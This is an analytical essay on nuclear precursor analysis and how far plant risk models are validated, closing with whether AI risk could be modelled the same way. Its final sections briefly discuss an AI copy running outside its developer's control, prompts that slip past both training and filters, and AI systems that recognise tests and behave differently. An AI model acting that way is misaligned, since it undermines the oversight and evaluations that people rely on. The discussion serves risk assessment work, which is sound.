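| 1995 | 10 | 1 |
| 1996 | 14 | 2 |
| 1997 | 5 | 0 |

In both 1990 and 1992, analysts set aside nearly twice as many events as they listed as precursors. They thought these events might matter but could not say how much.

In those years the analysts sorted all US reactors into eight classes of similar plants, and each class shared a set of event trees. For the events of 1994 they switched to 75 new models covering more than 100 reactors. The new models included more kinds of initiating event. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Belles, Cletcher and colleagues, 1995) explains that the models linked event trees for each class to fault trees for each plant's own systems. Three years later, no events were listed as impractical to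 analyze.

Better models probably made some of the events analysable, but the counts do not prove it. The biggest fall, from 51 to 19, came in 1993, a year before the new models. The lists for 1990 and 1993 also include events for which analysts lacked information, and a better model would not have helped with those. The selection rules changed too. From 1988 to 1992, the NRC office that chose the events used criteria aimed more at regulatory and safety issues than at risk. In 1993 the programme added every event that had led to a special inspection. That addition should have made the list longer, so it cannot explain the fall.

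The years from 1993 to 1997 make a better test, because the selection criteria stayed the same. The list of impractical events fell from 19 to 12 in the first year of the new models, and to 1 in the second. The number of precursors also fell, from 16 to 10 over those two years. Belles and colleagues attribute part of the first year's drop in precursors to comments from plant owners, which led analysts to credit more equipment and pushed some events below the threshold. Even so, the number of impractical events per precursor fell from about 1.2 to 0.1. It is plausible that the larger drop in impractical events came in the second year, since Sattison says that analysts kept improving the models after visits to each plant. However, the 1994 report also had a category of "interesting" events, which were not usually precursors but gave insight into unusual ways to lose cooling. Some of the nine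 events in that category that year, and the six the next, might otherwise have gone on the impractical list.

Earthquakes and high winds provide cleaner evidence. Until 2018, ASP analysts generally left earthquakes out when they scored an equipment fault, unless the fault concerned earthquake protection. The NRC says they did this because not all of its SPAR models included earthquakes. It finished adding them in December 2017, and scores for faults have included earthquake risk ever since. High winds followed in 2020. A diesel generator broken for three months in 2016 would have been just as useless after an earthquake as one broken in 2019, but only the 2019 score would include that possibility.

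In Germany, one criterion for screening events is whether the available methods and models can sensibly assess them, according to Babst and colleagues. They also describe events that were hard to model. In one, smoke from a transformer fire got into a control room. In another, overloaded connectors in the roof drainage pipes let rainwater into the reactor and turbine buildings. Inspectors have also found fire barriers with mineral wool missing from the gaps. Plant models usually assume that such barriers work as specified, and Babst and colleagues say that methods for modelling their failures in detail do not yet exist. They recommend that analysts extend the model after a surprising event, or at least test how much the new behaviour could matter, whatever score the event receives.

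Sattison similarly writes that the risk models may be inadequate if noteworthy events occur that analysts cannot map onto them. This advice makes sense only if people can recognise an event as noteworthy before any model includes it.

### Noticing a precursor

ASP screeners routinely pick out possible precursors before anyone runs a model. The first reviewers kept "any instance of two or more failures", any failure of a safety system when it was needed, and any other event they judged could have led to severe core damage.

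The people who wrote these rules already knew a good deal about how a core gets damaged, because they could not otherwise have listed the initiating events and safety systems to look for. The rules can also miss a whole type of event until somebody recognises how it could lead to core damage. In the late 1990s, according to Sattison, the programme recognised that losing one key component for a long time could matter even at a plant with enough backups. It then changed its computer search of the event reports to catch such cases.

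Corcoran defines a precursor, without using probabilities, as a situation that has some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one. His examples come from aircraft, submarines and hospitals as well as reactors. But he also says that people have no hope of detecting an anomaly as a precursor if they cannot imagine it as an ingredient of an accident. Before Three Mile Island, he writes, few reactor engineers would have believed that operators could misread the symptoms of a stuck-open relief valve. The Concorde programme recorded about half a dozen takeoffs with burst tyres, debris on the runway or both, but its staff apparently did not see that debris could destroy an aircraft until one was lost that way.

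People can miss warning signs even when they have a quantified risk model. In 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse found that boric acid had corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. Corcoran lists many earlier signs, including rust-coloured deposits, clogged filters in the radiation monitors and news of similar cracks at other plants. By then, the NRC had run its precursor programme for more than twenty years and had been building models for individual plants since 1994. After the discovery, its analysts scored the corrosion, together with other faults at the plant, at 6 × 10⁻³.

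Aviation relies on safety reports without scoring them. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have sent confidential accounts of hazards and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff read the reports and warn the organisations that can fix the problem. They don't calculate the probability of a crash, but they need to understand how an incorrect altitude or a confusing runway sign could lead to one.

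People can notice precursors without a quantified model. They need some path to harm in mind, but a sentence may be enough to describe it.

### Ranking without probabilities

Ranking precursors is harder. Corcoran treats a precursor as a near miss if the condition missing for an accident was very likely to be present, or if whatever prevented the accident was unlikely or fragile. Running a red light at a busy junction is a near miss because another car could easily have been crossing. This test works well for junctions because people have a rough idea of how often cars cross them. Corcoran admits that precursors to complex accidents that people do not fully understand are harder to prioritise.

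A reviewer could also count the further failures that an accident would have required. In the invented plant, a loss of power with both diesels available leaves four further failures: both diesels, the pump and the timely return of power. A 90-day diesel outage with no loss of power also leaves four: outside power, the other diesel, the pump and the timely return of power. The two cases tie on this count, but the first scored about ten times higher because a diesel is much more likely to fail when needed than outside power was to fail in those 90 days, and because a shared cause can disable both diesels. Counting safeguards gives a sensible order when they are about equally strong and fail independently, and the reviewer needs failure data to check both conditions.

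NRC analysts rely partly on judgement for fires and floods inside the plant, which most SPAR models still leave out. Suppose a steam-driven pump that supplies water to a boiling-water reactor was broken for some months. The analyst searches the company's fire studies, some of them from the mid-1990s, for fires that would also have disabled the other ways of getting water into the reactor. A fire that would have destroyed the pump anyway adds nothing to the fault's score, because the pump would have been lost with or without the fault. The NRC wants a judgement on whether the fires missing from the model would probably raise the score above the threshold, and does not expect an exact figure.

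NASA has the most developed alternative to the nuclear approach. Its *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (NASA, 2011) sets out a process for examining anomalies in space systems and identifying those that point to something worse. The process uses both analytical methods and "deliberative" ones, which rely on expert judgement. The handbook includes a tool for grading anomalies in this way and a numerical measure, the Anomalous Condition Risk Index.

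This is evidence that an organisation can sort anomalies without running each one through a full plant model, but NASA does have risk models. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, by Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, calls precursor analysis a bridge between those models and the anomalies. The models often rest on historical or generic failure statistics, while the anomalies show which failure mechanisms are at work in the system. NASA's process shows that an organisation can do much of the ranking by judgement when it already has risk models to build on, but it is weaker evidence about a field that has none.

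Ranking doesn't need a model as detailed as a SPAR model, either. Oak Ridge National Laboratory said in its report on 1992 that its method gave a reasonable estimate of an event's significance without trees that modeled individual components. Even with the crude event trees in the NRC's first report, plus special trees for events that did not fit, analysts identified three major events: Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco and a cable fire. Most engineers would probably have picked the same three without a calculation. The model is more useful for ranking less serious events, where an unremarkable fault that lasted for months may be worse than an alarming fire.

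### What survives without the numbers

An event tree with no probabilities on it is still a risk model of a sort, and it keeps some of the six functions.

| Function | Without probabilities |
|---|---|
| Fix the end state | Survives. People choose the end state, and the choice needs no calculation. |
| Decide which events count | Survives in part. Rules can pick out candidates, but any cut-off rests on judgement. |
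| Order events by closeness | Survives in part. Reviewers can rank similar events, and extreme ones, but not a storm against a hidden fault. |
| Give a common unit | Lost. |
| Allow adding up | Lost. Reviewers can count events, but the count gives the largest and smallest equal weight. |
| Show which safeguards remained | Mostly survives. The tree shows the safeguards but not how much each was worth. |

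Without the risk model, events have no common unit of risk, so their risks cannot be added into a total. Analysts then could not say that two events out of 74 accounted for most of a decade's risk, or that the risk from precursors has stayed level.

Sattison says that a precursor programme requires risk assessment in the industry to be mature enough to give confidence that analysts have identified the potential accident sequences. The models should need changes only to reflect how particular plants are built and run. By his account, the ASP programme did not meet this condition when it began. Its early models were "less than adequate", and analysts rebuilt them several times over the next 15 years. The NRC still lists improving its plant models among the programme's aims, and gives common-cause failures and operators' recovery actions as examples of what it has learned about from events.

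It therefore seems too strict to require a mature risk model before starting a programme, since the ASP programme found many of the gaps in its models by trying to score real events. It is more reasonable to require one before relying on a score of 8 × 10⁻⁴, which means little if the model leaves out an important path to core damage or gives the wrong probabilities for the paths it includes.

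## In what sense the plant model is validated

A score of 8 × 10⁻⁴ is only as reliable as the plant model used to calculate it. A plant model can be called validated in any of four senses: its failure rates match operating records, its assumptions about how much cooling is enough agree with calculations and experiments, independent experts have reviewed its structure against a standard, or its predicted accident frequency matches the accidents that have happened. Nuclear PRA does well on failure rates. Accidents are too rare for a strong test of the predicted frequency, and the weak tests tried so far do not all support the models.

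### Failure rates of parts

Emergency generators fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) gives yearly records for 93 US reactors. In 2024 their generators failed to start 8 times in 3,828 attempts, or about once in 480. The counts from 1998 to 2024 total 301 failures in about 113,000 attempts.

The NRC has compared such counts with the values in earlier PRAs. Siu and colleagues report general agreement for individual components. Analysts also compared five types of system. The operating records and the PRAs were reasonably consistent for four of them, and there was too little experience to judge the fifth. Early PRAs used expert judgement to estimate how often some initiating events occur, and these estimates turned out to be too high.

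Some of this agreement is unsurprising because PRA analysts take their failure rates from operating records. For that reason, *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) does not accept the NRC's reliability studies as independent evidence that a risk assessment is accurate. Failure rates estimated from past data would be more convincing evidence if they predicted later failures.

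The dispute over Duane Arnold's diesels allows a rough test of this kind. Hunter assumed that a running diesel stops 1.52 × 10⁻³ times per hour, while NextEra argued for 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. Ma's records for 2020 to 2024 contain 24 such failures in 36,781 hours, compared with about 56 expected at Hunter's rate and 31 at NextEra's. Hunter's rate was close to that of the previous decade, when generators stopped 141 times in 84,169 hours, or 1.7 × 10⁻³ times per hour, but the rate then fell by more than half. The sources may define a failure slightly differently, but an error of about a factor of two is modest for this kind of work, and five years of data were enough to reveal it.

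Few numbers in a plant model have this much evidence behind them. As head of the NRC's research office, Minogue (1983) pointed out in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* that the first precursor study had estimated the failure rate of the backup water supply to the steam generators from just eight events. Ma's figure for losing a plant's whole emergency power supply during a 24-hour run, 1.8 × 10⁻³ on average, comes from a calculation with the SPAR fault trees, not from a count of such losses. The error probabilities for crews using portable equipment, which mattered so much at Duane Arnold, were placeholders.

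### How much cooling is enough

Fault trees give the chance that a pump or generator fails. The analyst also has to decide how many pumps or generators the plant needs, how soon, and for how long. These rules are called success criteria. A typical US plant needs one emergency generator after losing outside power, but Ma lists the two Peach Bottom reactors as needing two of their four. If a criterion is wrong, the model will assign sequences to the wrong end state even if every failure rate is correct.

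Engineers derive the rules from simulations of how quickly water boils away and fuel heats up, and they compare the simulations with experiments where they can. *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for when data on the whole system are scarce. Analysts gather evidence on smaller parts of the system and combine the uncertainties. They accept the simulation if the resulting risk estimate is still safely within the regulator's limits. Bui and colleagues have applied the method to a simulation of fires in nuclear plants. The method can show that a simulation is good enough for a particular decision, provided that the analysts have found all the important uncertainties, but an inaccurate simulation can still pass.

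Some success criteria have had little support of any kind. One such criterion, which Hunter removed from the Duane Arnold model, counted every blackout longer than 72 hours as core damage. Keeping it would have made the storm count as a significant precursor.

NRC staff call rules of this kind "game over" modelling. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model in which any flood above a certain height destroys the core. The assumption overstates the value of a higher sea wall relative to watertight doors or faster repairs, even though it looks cautious.

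### The structure of the trees

The ASP programme's first event trees were generic. Their branches stood for functions, such as emergency cooling, rather than a particular plant's pumps and valves. The four initiating events were a loss of the main water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, a loss of outside power, a small leak of cooling water and a break in a steam line. Analysts chose the first two because they were the most likely serious disturbances, and the last two because they would test many of the safety systems. To allow for repairs, analysts weighted each observed failure by 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how likely they thought the crew was to fix it in time.

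Although these models were "less than adequate", Sattison says they were detailed enough for their original purpose of estimating an industry-wide average. Few plants had a PRA that could have supported better models. The models then changed repeatedly.

| Year of the events | Models |
|---|---|
| 1969–81 | Two sets of event trees, one for each reactor type |
| 1984–86 | Seven classes of plant, with each system divided into its parallel sets of equipment |
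| 1987 | Eight classes of pressurised-water reactor instead of four, and a better treatment of batteries running down in a blackout |
| 1988–93 | Eight classes in all, with leaks from pump seals during a blackout modelled explicitly |
| 1994 | 75 models with plant-specific fault trees, and new initiating events such as a ruptured steam-generator tube |

More detail did not always improve the models. Sattison explains that a very plant-specific model leaves analysts with too few data to evaluate events confidently, while a very generic one gives little insight. The end states also changed. Until 1988, some sequences ended in a state called "core vulnerable". Analysts then reassigned each of these sequences to either success or core damage, so an event from 1987 could have scored differently a year later even though the plant had not changed.

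Many of the outside experts who reviewed the early work disliked it. In September 1982 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, concluded that the first precursor report had overestimated the frequency of core damage by a factor of thirty. According to Minogue, INPO said that the event trees did not adequately reflect the equipment in real plants, and that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising and counted some irrelevant failures. INPO also gave credit for safety improvements made after Three Mile Island, and it added the reactors' operating time up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those extra years.

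The complaint about the trees was reasonable, and later analysts did credit more equipment. But improvements made after 1979 could not have lowered the risk in the 1970s, and adding operating time without its precursors was bound to lower the estimate. After considering the reviews, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and its contractor, Science Applications, reduced their estimate by about a quarter. Experts looking at the same 169 events therefore disagreed widely about how much to reduce the estimate, with answers ranging from about a quarter to a factor of thirty.

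Some of the reviewing was not very independent either. Science Applications employees wrote both the 1982 precursor report, NUREG/CR-2497, and *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983). The comments from plant owners were probably more useful. Oak Ridge sent them a draft of its next report without the probabilities, and more than 80% replied with details about their equipment or the events.

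Reviewers can now compare a PRA with a published standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. According to Rae and colleagues, the standard is mainly meant to ensure that analysts document their work in enough detail for experts to review it. Experts must still judge whether a PRA meets the standard.

Rae and colleagues doubt that this is sufficient, because different teams can get very different answers. In benchmark exercises, teams used the same data about the same plant to estimate the risk of deaths from a gas release. Their estimates commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and sometimes by a factor of a million. These were not nuclear plants, and the teams could choose their own methods. NRC analysts share models, data and written procedures, so they should agree much more closely, but a mistake in any of these can affect all of their estimates.

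Results from a simpler nuclear model are more encouraging. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) presents a generic model of a pressurised-water reactor with 249 basic events, the individual failures and errors at the bottom of the fault trees. The model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 21,730, according to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018). The 2022 paper reports good agreement between its generic models and published results from detailed PRAs, so the core damage frequency does not seem to depend much on the finest details. However, this is still a comparison between models, and it would not reveal a type of accident missing from all of them.

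### Predicted and observed accidents

INPO objected to an estimated core damage frequency of between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979. Sattison gives a single figure of 2.3 × 10⁻³, or one accident in about 430 reactor-years. The PRAs published by early 1983 averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly eight times lower.

The precursor study agreed more closely with WASH-1400, with many of its figures for initiating events and failures of safety functions within a factor of ten. But its estimate of the overall frequency of core damage was 10 to 100 times higher than those of some PRAs. Individual figures can be this close while the totals differ so much because errors multiply along an accident sequence. If three probabilities are each three times too low, their product is 27 times too low. Minogue thought the differences came mainly from common-cause failures and subtle interactions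 between systems, which the PRAs of the time could not model. He called the frequency of core damage the study's least reliable result because it was the furthest from anything analysts had observed.

Three Mile Island, which the study gave a score of 1, accounts for much of the gap. By Wheatley and colleagues' count, US reactors had run for about 860 reactor-years before 1980, so this one accident adds at least 1.2 × 10⁻³ to the estimate, more than half of the 2.3 × 10⁻³. Minogue argued that the precursor and PRA results were "not inconsistent" once he excluded Three Mile Island, a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and the loss of instruments at Rancho Seco. He assumed that engineers had fixed the causes of all three. Even if they had, removing the three worst events makes it much easier for the record to agree with the predictions.

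For 1980 and 1981 the estimate fell to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about fourteen times lower. Plants had improved their equipment and training after Three Mile Island, so some of the fall was probably real. But analysts had also begun to give partial credit for emergency core cooling in which operators pump water in and let it escape through relief valves. Neither year had an accident, which would have added a score of 1, and a draft listed only eight precursors above 10⁻³. The report on 1980–81 could not show that every decrease in the underlying failure rates was statistically significant.

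#### Counting the same accident more than once

There is also a statistical objection, which would apply even if the plant model were perfect. Suppose core damage requires an initiating event and the failure of two independent safeguards, each of which fails with probability *p*. The true probability of core damage after an initiating event is *p*². An ASP analyst counts a safeguard that failed as 1 and a safeguard that worked as *p*. Averaged over many events, each safeguard therefore contributes

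*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *p* ≈ 2*p*

and the average score is about 4*p*², four times the true probability. If *p* is 1 in 100, the scores suggest four accidents in 10,000 initiating events, when the true rate is one. With three safeguards, the sum is about eight times too high. The same accident enters the total several times: when one safeguard has failed and the other might have, when the reverse happens, when both fail, and when both work but might not have.

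Each score still correctly gives the probability of core damage, given the failures that occurred. The error comes from adding up the scores and treating the total as an accident frequency. Minogue's memo lists double counting among the method's problems, and statisticians have proposed several corrections. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* uses events from 1990 to 1993 to compare the simple sum with methods from Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson, to find out how large the upward bias is in practice. Nobody knows the true frequency, so this comparison can show how far the methods differ but not which is right.

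NRC staff later wrote that they believed the downward trend in the precursor results but considered the core damage frequency inferred from them very uncertain. The models used generic trees and failure rates, left out earthquakes, floods and high winds, and had only recently begun to cover accidents during shutdown. Even the trend is doubtful, given Sattison's warning about the changing methods.

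#### The worldwide record

Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents at commercial power reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. This gives an average of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. If the true frequency had been 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.15.

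People disagree about whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three, and whether to include Chernobyl, which had a Soviet-designed reactor. The choice greatly affects the probabilities in the table, which gives the chance of at least the stated number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, assuming they occur independently and at a constant rate.

| Count | If the true frequency is 10⁻⁵ | If it is 10⁻⁴ |
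|---|---|---|
| Five reactors | 1 in 1.8 million | 2% |
| Three accidents, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 2,000 | 19% |
| Two accidents, without Chernobyl | 1% | 44% |

The three Fukushima reactors failed because of the same tsunami, so the assumption of independence is wrong for the count of five. On either of the other counts, a worldwide average of 10⁻⁵ is hard to defend, but 10⁻⁴ is plausible. The record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the world's reactors have averaged 10⁻⁵ since the start of nuclear power.

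The evidence against a PRA of a present-day American plant is much weaker, because the worldwide record includes other designs and decades of older practice. Recent estimates of core damage frequency for US plants run from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, US reactors ran for about 3,440 reactor-years after 1979 without core damage. This is enough to rule out frequencies above about 9 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, but not to distinguish 10⁻⁴ from 10⁻⁵. To show that the frequency was below 10⁻⁵, the industry would need about 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, which would take 93 reactors more than 3,000 years.

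Precursors provide more data, and Wheatley and colleagues use them to estimate a US frequency of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ since 1980. They say this supports the PRA estimates below 10⁻⁴. The support is partly circular, since the precursors' scores come from PRA models. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the precursor analysis is complete, and that it may not fully capture the rarest accidents.

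### Missing sequences

The Lewis Committee's complaint about understated uncertainty applies to Hunter's 90% range for Duane Arnold as well as to WASH-1400. Hunter's range reflects uncertainty in the failure data, so it cannot include the risk from a sequence that is missing from the model. The committee thought that unidentified sequences might add only "a small increment" to the overall risk. Wheatley and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a list of sequences is complete, and they report that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the US precursors of any real significance between 2000 and 2010.

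Minogue thought that PRA could readily have predicted the general course of the accident at Three Mile Island, but could not model the operators' mistake well. He found that the eight highest-scoring precursors of 1980 and 1981 all belonged to known classes of accident, although some involved unusual failures. Rancho Seco, where the loss of instruments led to rapid overcooling of the reactor, arguably belonged to a new class. On this evidence, the early PRAs included most of the main routes to core damage, but not all the equipment failures and human actions that could set a plant on them.

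Fukushima exposed larger gaps. Analysts worldwide had concentrated on failures inside the plant and generally discounted external floods, according to Siu, Compton and colleagues. PRAs also usually treated one reactor at a time. At Fukushima, trucks with mobile generators began to arrive about six hours after the blackout, and workers connected one to a system at Unit 2 the following afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the equipment and its connections. A model of Unit 2 alone would include the truck as a source of backup power but could not represent the explosion.

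Smaller floods matter too. The same tsunami stayed below the ground level of the Onagawa plant, further up the coast, but water still got past a barrier and caused significant flooding. Inspections of US plants ordered by the NRC after Fukushima revealed similar problems with flood barriers and procedures. Some plants faced significant risk from floods well below the level they were designed to withstand.

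In September 2011 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to carry out a PRA of a whole two-reactor site, including shutdown, accidents at both reactors, and spent fuel in pools and dry storage. Fourteen years later, the staff released a draft of *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025), the overview volume on shutdown. The draft's main analysis describes the plant as it was in 2012, with a separate calculation for newer equipment, and the draft warns that some technical aspects were simplified or not fully addressed. Analysts can fill the gaps in a plant model, but the work is slow and the plant keeps changing.

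### Two defences of the models

Defenders of PRA often say it does not need to get the total risk right. George Apostolakis, who later became an NRC commissioner, answered critics in 2004 by arguing that putting numbers on scenarios helps people set priorities and see where they need more information. Rae and colleagues note that he did not defend the overall risk figure. Wheatley and colleagues also think PRA is more useful for comparing options than for measuring absolute risk.

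This is a good defence when the gap between two events is large. If a model makes every score three times too high, the order does not change. None of the alternative assumptions Hunter tried lowered Duane Arnold's score by as much as half, so it would take a very large error to put the storm below the Waterford fire.

But a missing sequence does not affect every event equally. While the ASP programme left out earthquakes, for example, it gave some faults the wrong rank as well as the wrong score. In June 1980 Browns Ferry failed to shut down its chain reaction. The calculated probability of core damage was about 3 × 10⁻⁴, too low for the list of dominant precursors, mainly because the shutdown system had worked not long before. Minogue still considered the event a precursor of considerable importance. The NRC also needs more than a ranking, because it uses absolute thresholds to decide which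 events to call precursors and which to report to Congress.

The other defence is that engineers correct the model in response to events. WASH-1400 gave only a cursory analysis of the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, for example, but engineers learned from the fire and developed detailed methods for the later PRAs of the Zion and Indian Point plants. Studies can also lead to corrections without an accident. After French analysts showed that the risk during shutdown could be comparable to the risk at full power, the NRC commissioned shutdown studies of two American plants.

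But correcting the model depends on people accepting the lessons of an event. Floods struck the Blayais plant in France in 1999 and the Madras plant in India in 2004, yet analysts were still discounting external floods when the tsunami reached Fukushima. Even an accepted lesson may not reach every model. Half a century after the Browns Ferry fire, most SPAR models still leave out fires inside the plant. Experience clearly improves the models, but the improvement may come only after an accident.

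### A weaker word

It is fair to call the failure rates of common parts "validated", but the plant model as a whole is better described as "tested". Engineers have compared the model with hundreds of real events and corrected many of the errors they found in its trees and numbers. They have not shown that its core damage frequency is right, and the accident record is too short for them to do so soon.

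Experience has not confirmed the plant model's accident predictions, which weakens the contrast with AI. AI researchers would not need such confirmation before they began scoring incidents either, since the ASP programme began without it. The contrast remains because nuclear analysts have a model specific enough for a clogged strainer to expose a mistake in it, and thousands of tests a year from which to estimate how often a diesel generator fails to start.

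## Which conditions make such a model possible, and whether AI meets them

Engineers could build such a specific model because of how reactors work and how companies run them. A plant model depends on five conditions:

1. People agree on the end state.
2. Analysts can list the paths that lead to it.
3. The system has parts whose failures analysts can estimate separately.
4. The design stays the same for long enough to gather data.
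5. Nobody is choosing the path.

Reactors do not meet these conditions perfectly, so it would be unfair to demand that AI does. More research could remove some of AI's shortfalls, which come from gaps in current knowledge, but others are shortfalls in principle and would remain however much people learned about the systems.

### An agreed end state

For reactors the end state is core damage, which engineers can check for and which comes before any large release of radioactive material. AI has no agreed end state. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of many varied and overlapping entries, as a sign that AI risks are less standardised than risks in other fields. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls for assessors to trace harms all the way from an AI system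 into society. For a reactor, that would mean scoring every event by the illness it might cause, which is much more uncertain than scoring it by the chance of core damage.

But people chose core damage as the outcome to model, and they could choose something similar for AI. A developer might use "a copy of the system runs for a day on a computer the developer does not control". Engineers could check whether that had happened, and it would come before most of the harm that people fear from a runaway system. Jackson and colleagues similarly limit their paper to catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control.

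AI, however, would need several end states. A runaway copy is not a step towards an engineered epidemic, which somebody could cause with a chatbot that never left its developer's servers. Scores for these two end states could not be compared unless people also agreed how bad each was. Some harms, such as a slow decline in public trust, have no clear moment at which a sequence could stop. For sudden, physical harms, though, the missing condition is agreement, which is possible in principle.

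### Paths that can be listed

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) states that a reliable risk analysis needs a realistic and "in principle complete" description of how a harm could come about. Physics helps nuclear analysts produce one, because a core overheats only if it produces more heat than the cooling removes. Every path to core damage, including those nobody has thought of, must upset that balance. Analysts can therefore list the ways to upset it, even if they miss some of the causes.

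They do miss causes. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of zirconium broke off inside it and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, by Leveson, describes a more recent case. An experienced team studied a fertiliser plant before it opened, using a standard method that considers how each part of a process could deviate from its design. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve to close, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

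The list for AI is longer and less bounded. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can clearly specify how nuclear and aerospace systems fail, but not how the most advanced AI systems fail, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. Wisakanto and colleagues add that AI systems can create failure paths that are missing from the analysts' diagrams.

Some AI threats do involve a fixed set of steps. Anyone who wants to release a pathogen has to obtain it, grow it and spread it, whichever AI system they consult. Analysts can already list those steps because biology sets them. But they cannot, even in principle, list every way an AI system might help with a step, because people use these systems partly to get solutions they had not thought of.

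Dulac and colleagues object that safety does not require a complete list of accident causes. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking, and engineers can often prevent a whole class of accidents by removing the hazard. This is a good argument about prevention, including in AI, but it does not help an analyst score a near miss, because the score depends on how likely the remaining steps to an accident were.

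### Parts that can be estimated separately

The plant model multiplies and adds the failure probabilities of parts. This is easiest for machines such as diesel generators, and nuclear analysts already struggle to do this for people, software and design errors.

#### People and design errors

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives an example in her earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World*. An Air Force system had a relief valve and a backup. An operator ordered the first valve to open, and two indicators showed that it had, but it had stayed shut. Engineers had wired the indicators to show only that power had reached the valve. The operator therefore left the backup closed, and the system exploded. A detailed PRA had correctly shown that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it didn't account for the wiring. The relief valve at Three Mile Island had an indicator with the same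 flaw, which helps explain why the operators thought it was shut.

An analyst who counted this as a human error would need to assign it a probability. A general error rate for valve operators would be far too low, because what the indicators showed made the operator's mistake almost certain.

#### Control software

Digital control causes similar problems. In a project that ran from 2017 to 2021, six organisations each built a PRA for the same simplified, fictional reactor, using the same reliability data. They concentrated on the digital protection system, which detects trouble and starts the safety equipment. Its four divisions were functionally identical, so the results depended heavily on common-cause failures. Porthin, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C*, report that the teams' choices about which components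 could fail together caused "an extreme variability of results". The teams had to agree on a cautious rule for those choices before they could learn anything from the rest of the comparison.

They also had to use illustrative probabilities for software failures because there was so little data. Three years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* still describes robust reliability estimates for digital components as a challenge.

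#### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson thinks better failure data would not solve the problem. She argues that more and more accidents come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands.

Workers were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and the procedure was to warm it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed the catalyst and the ethylbenzene could not react. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The reaction produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in another vessel rose too high, and an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. The trapped gas raised the pressure faster than the relief valves could release it,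 which led to an explosion. Leveson points out that the protective devices worked as designed. An analyst who knew the exact failure rate of every device could still have failed to predict the explosion.

Once analysts know about such an interaction, they can add it to a fault tree. Leveson answers that engineers who know enough about a design flaw to measure it should fix it instead. That is sensible advice for designers, but ASP analysts score flaws after their discovery, including some that dated from the plant's construction, to find out how dangerous they had been. Her objection therefore weakens a predicted accident frequency more than it weakens the score of a known fault.

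Leveson's own method treats safety as a control problem. Analysts diagram the people, software and machines that control a process, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could lead to them. AI developers could use this method without failure rates. It would help them see which safeguards remained after an incident, but not give them a probability.

#### What counts as a part in AI

Wisakanto and colleagues compare AI with a power grid. An engineer can divide a grid into generators, lines and breakers, and combine their failure rates. Developers train a modern AI system instead of assembling it from parts with known functions, and nobody can yet divide it this way, despite research into its internal workings.

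The safeguards around an AI system are easier to divide into parts. A developer can separately test a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a monitor that watches an agent's actions, and the staff who review the monitor's alarms. Common-cause failure is still a worry, because wording that gets past the system's training may also get past a filter built with similar technology. Leveson's objection also applies. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, several AI systems working together can behave in ways that are hard to predict from studying each one alone. And in many cases of misuse, nothing fails in the ordinary sense, because the system does what its user asked.

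This looks like a gap in current knowledge. No known principle prevents researchers from finding parts in these systems that they can study separately, though they may find none as independent as two diesel generators.

### Failure rates and systems that recognise a test

To work around the lack of parts, an analyst could treat the whole AI system as one part and count how often it misbehaves in tests, as engineers do with diesel generators. The count is useful only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

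Wisakanto and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Even well-understood AI risks vary with context, so a rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another. Testers can reduce this problem by using more realistic tasks. A harder problem is that AI systems can change their behaviour through "situationally aware reasoning", which takes account of the system's own circumstances, including whether somebody is testing it.

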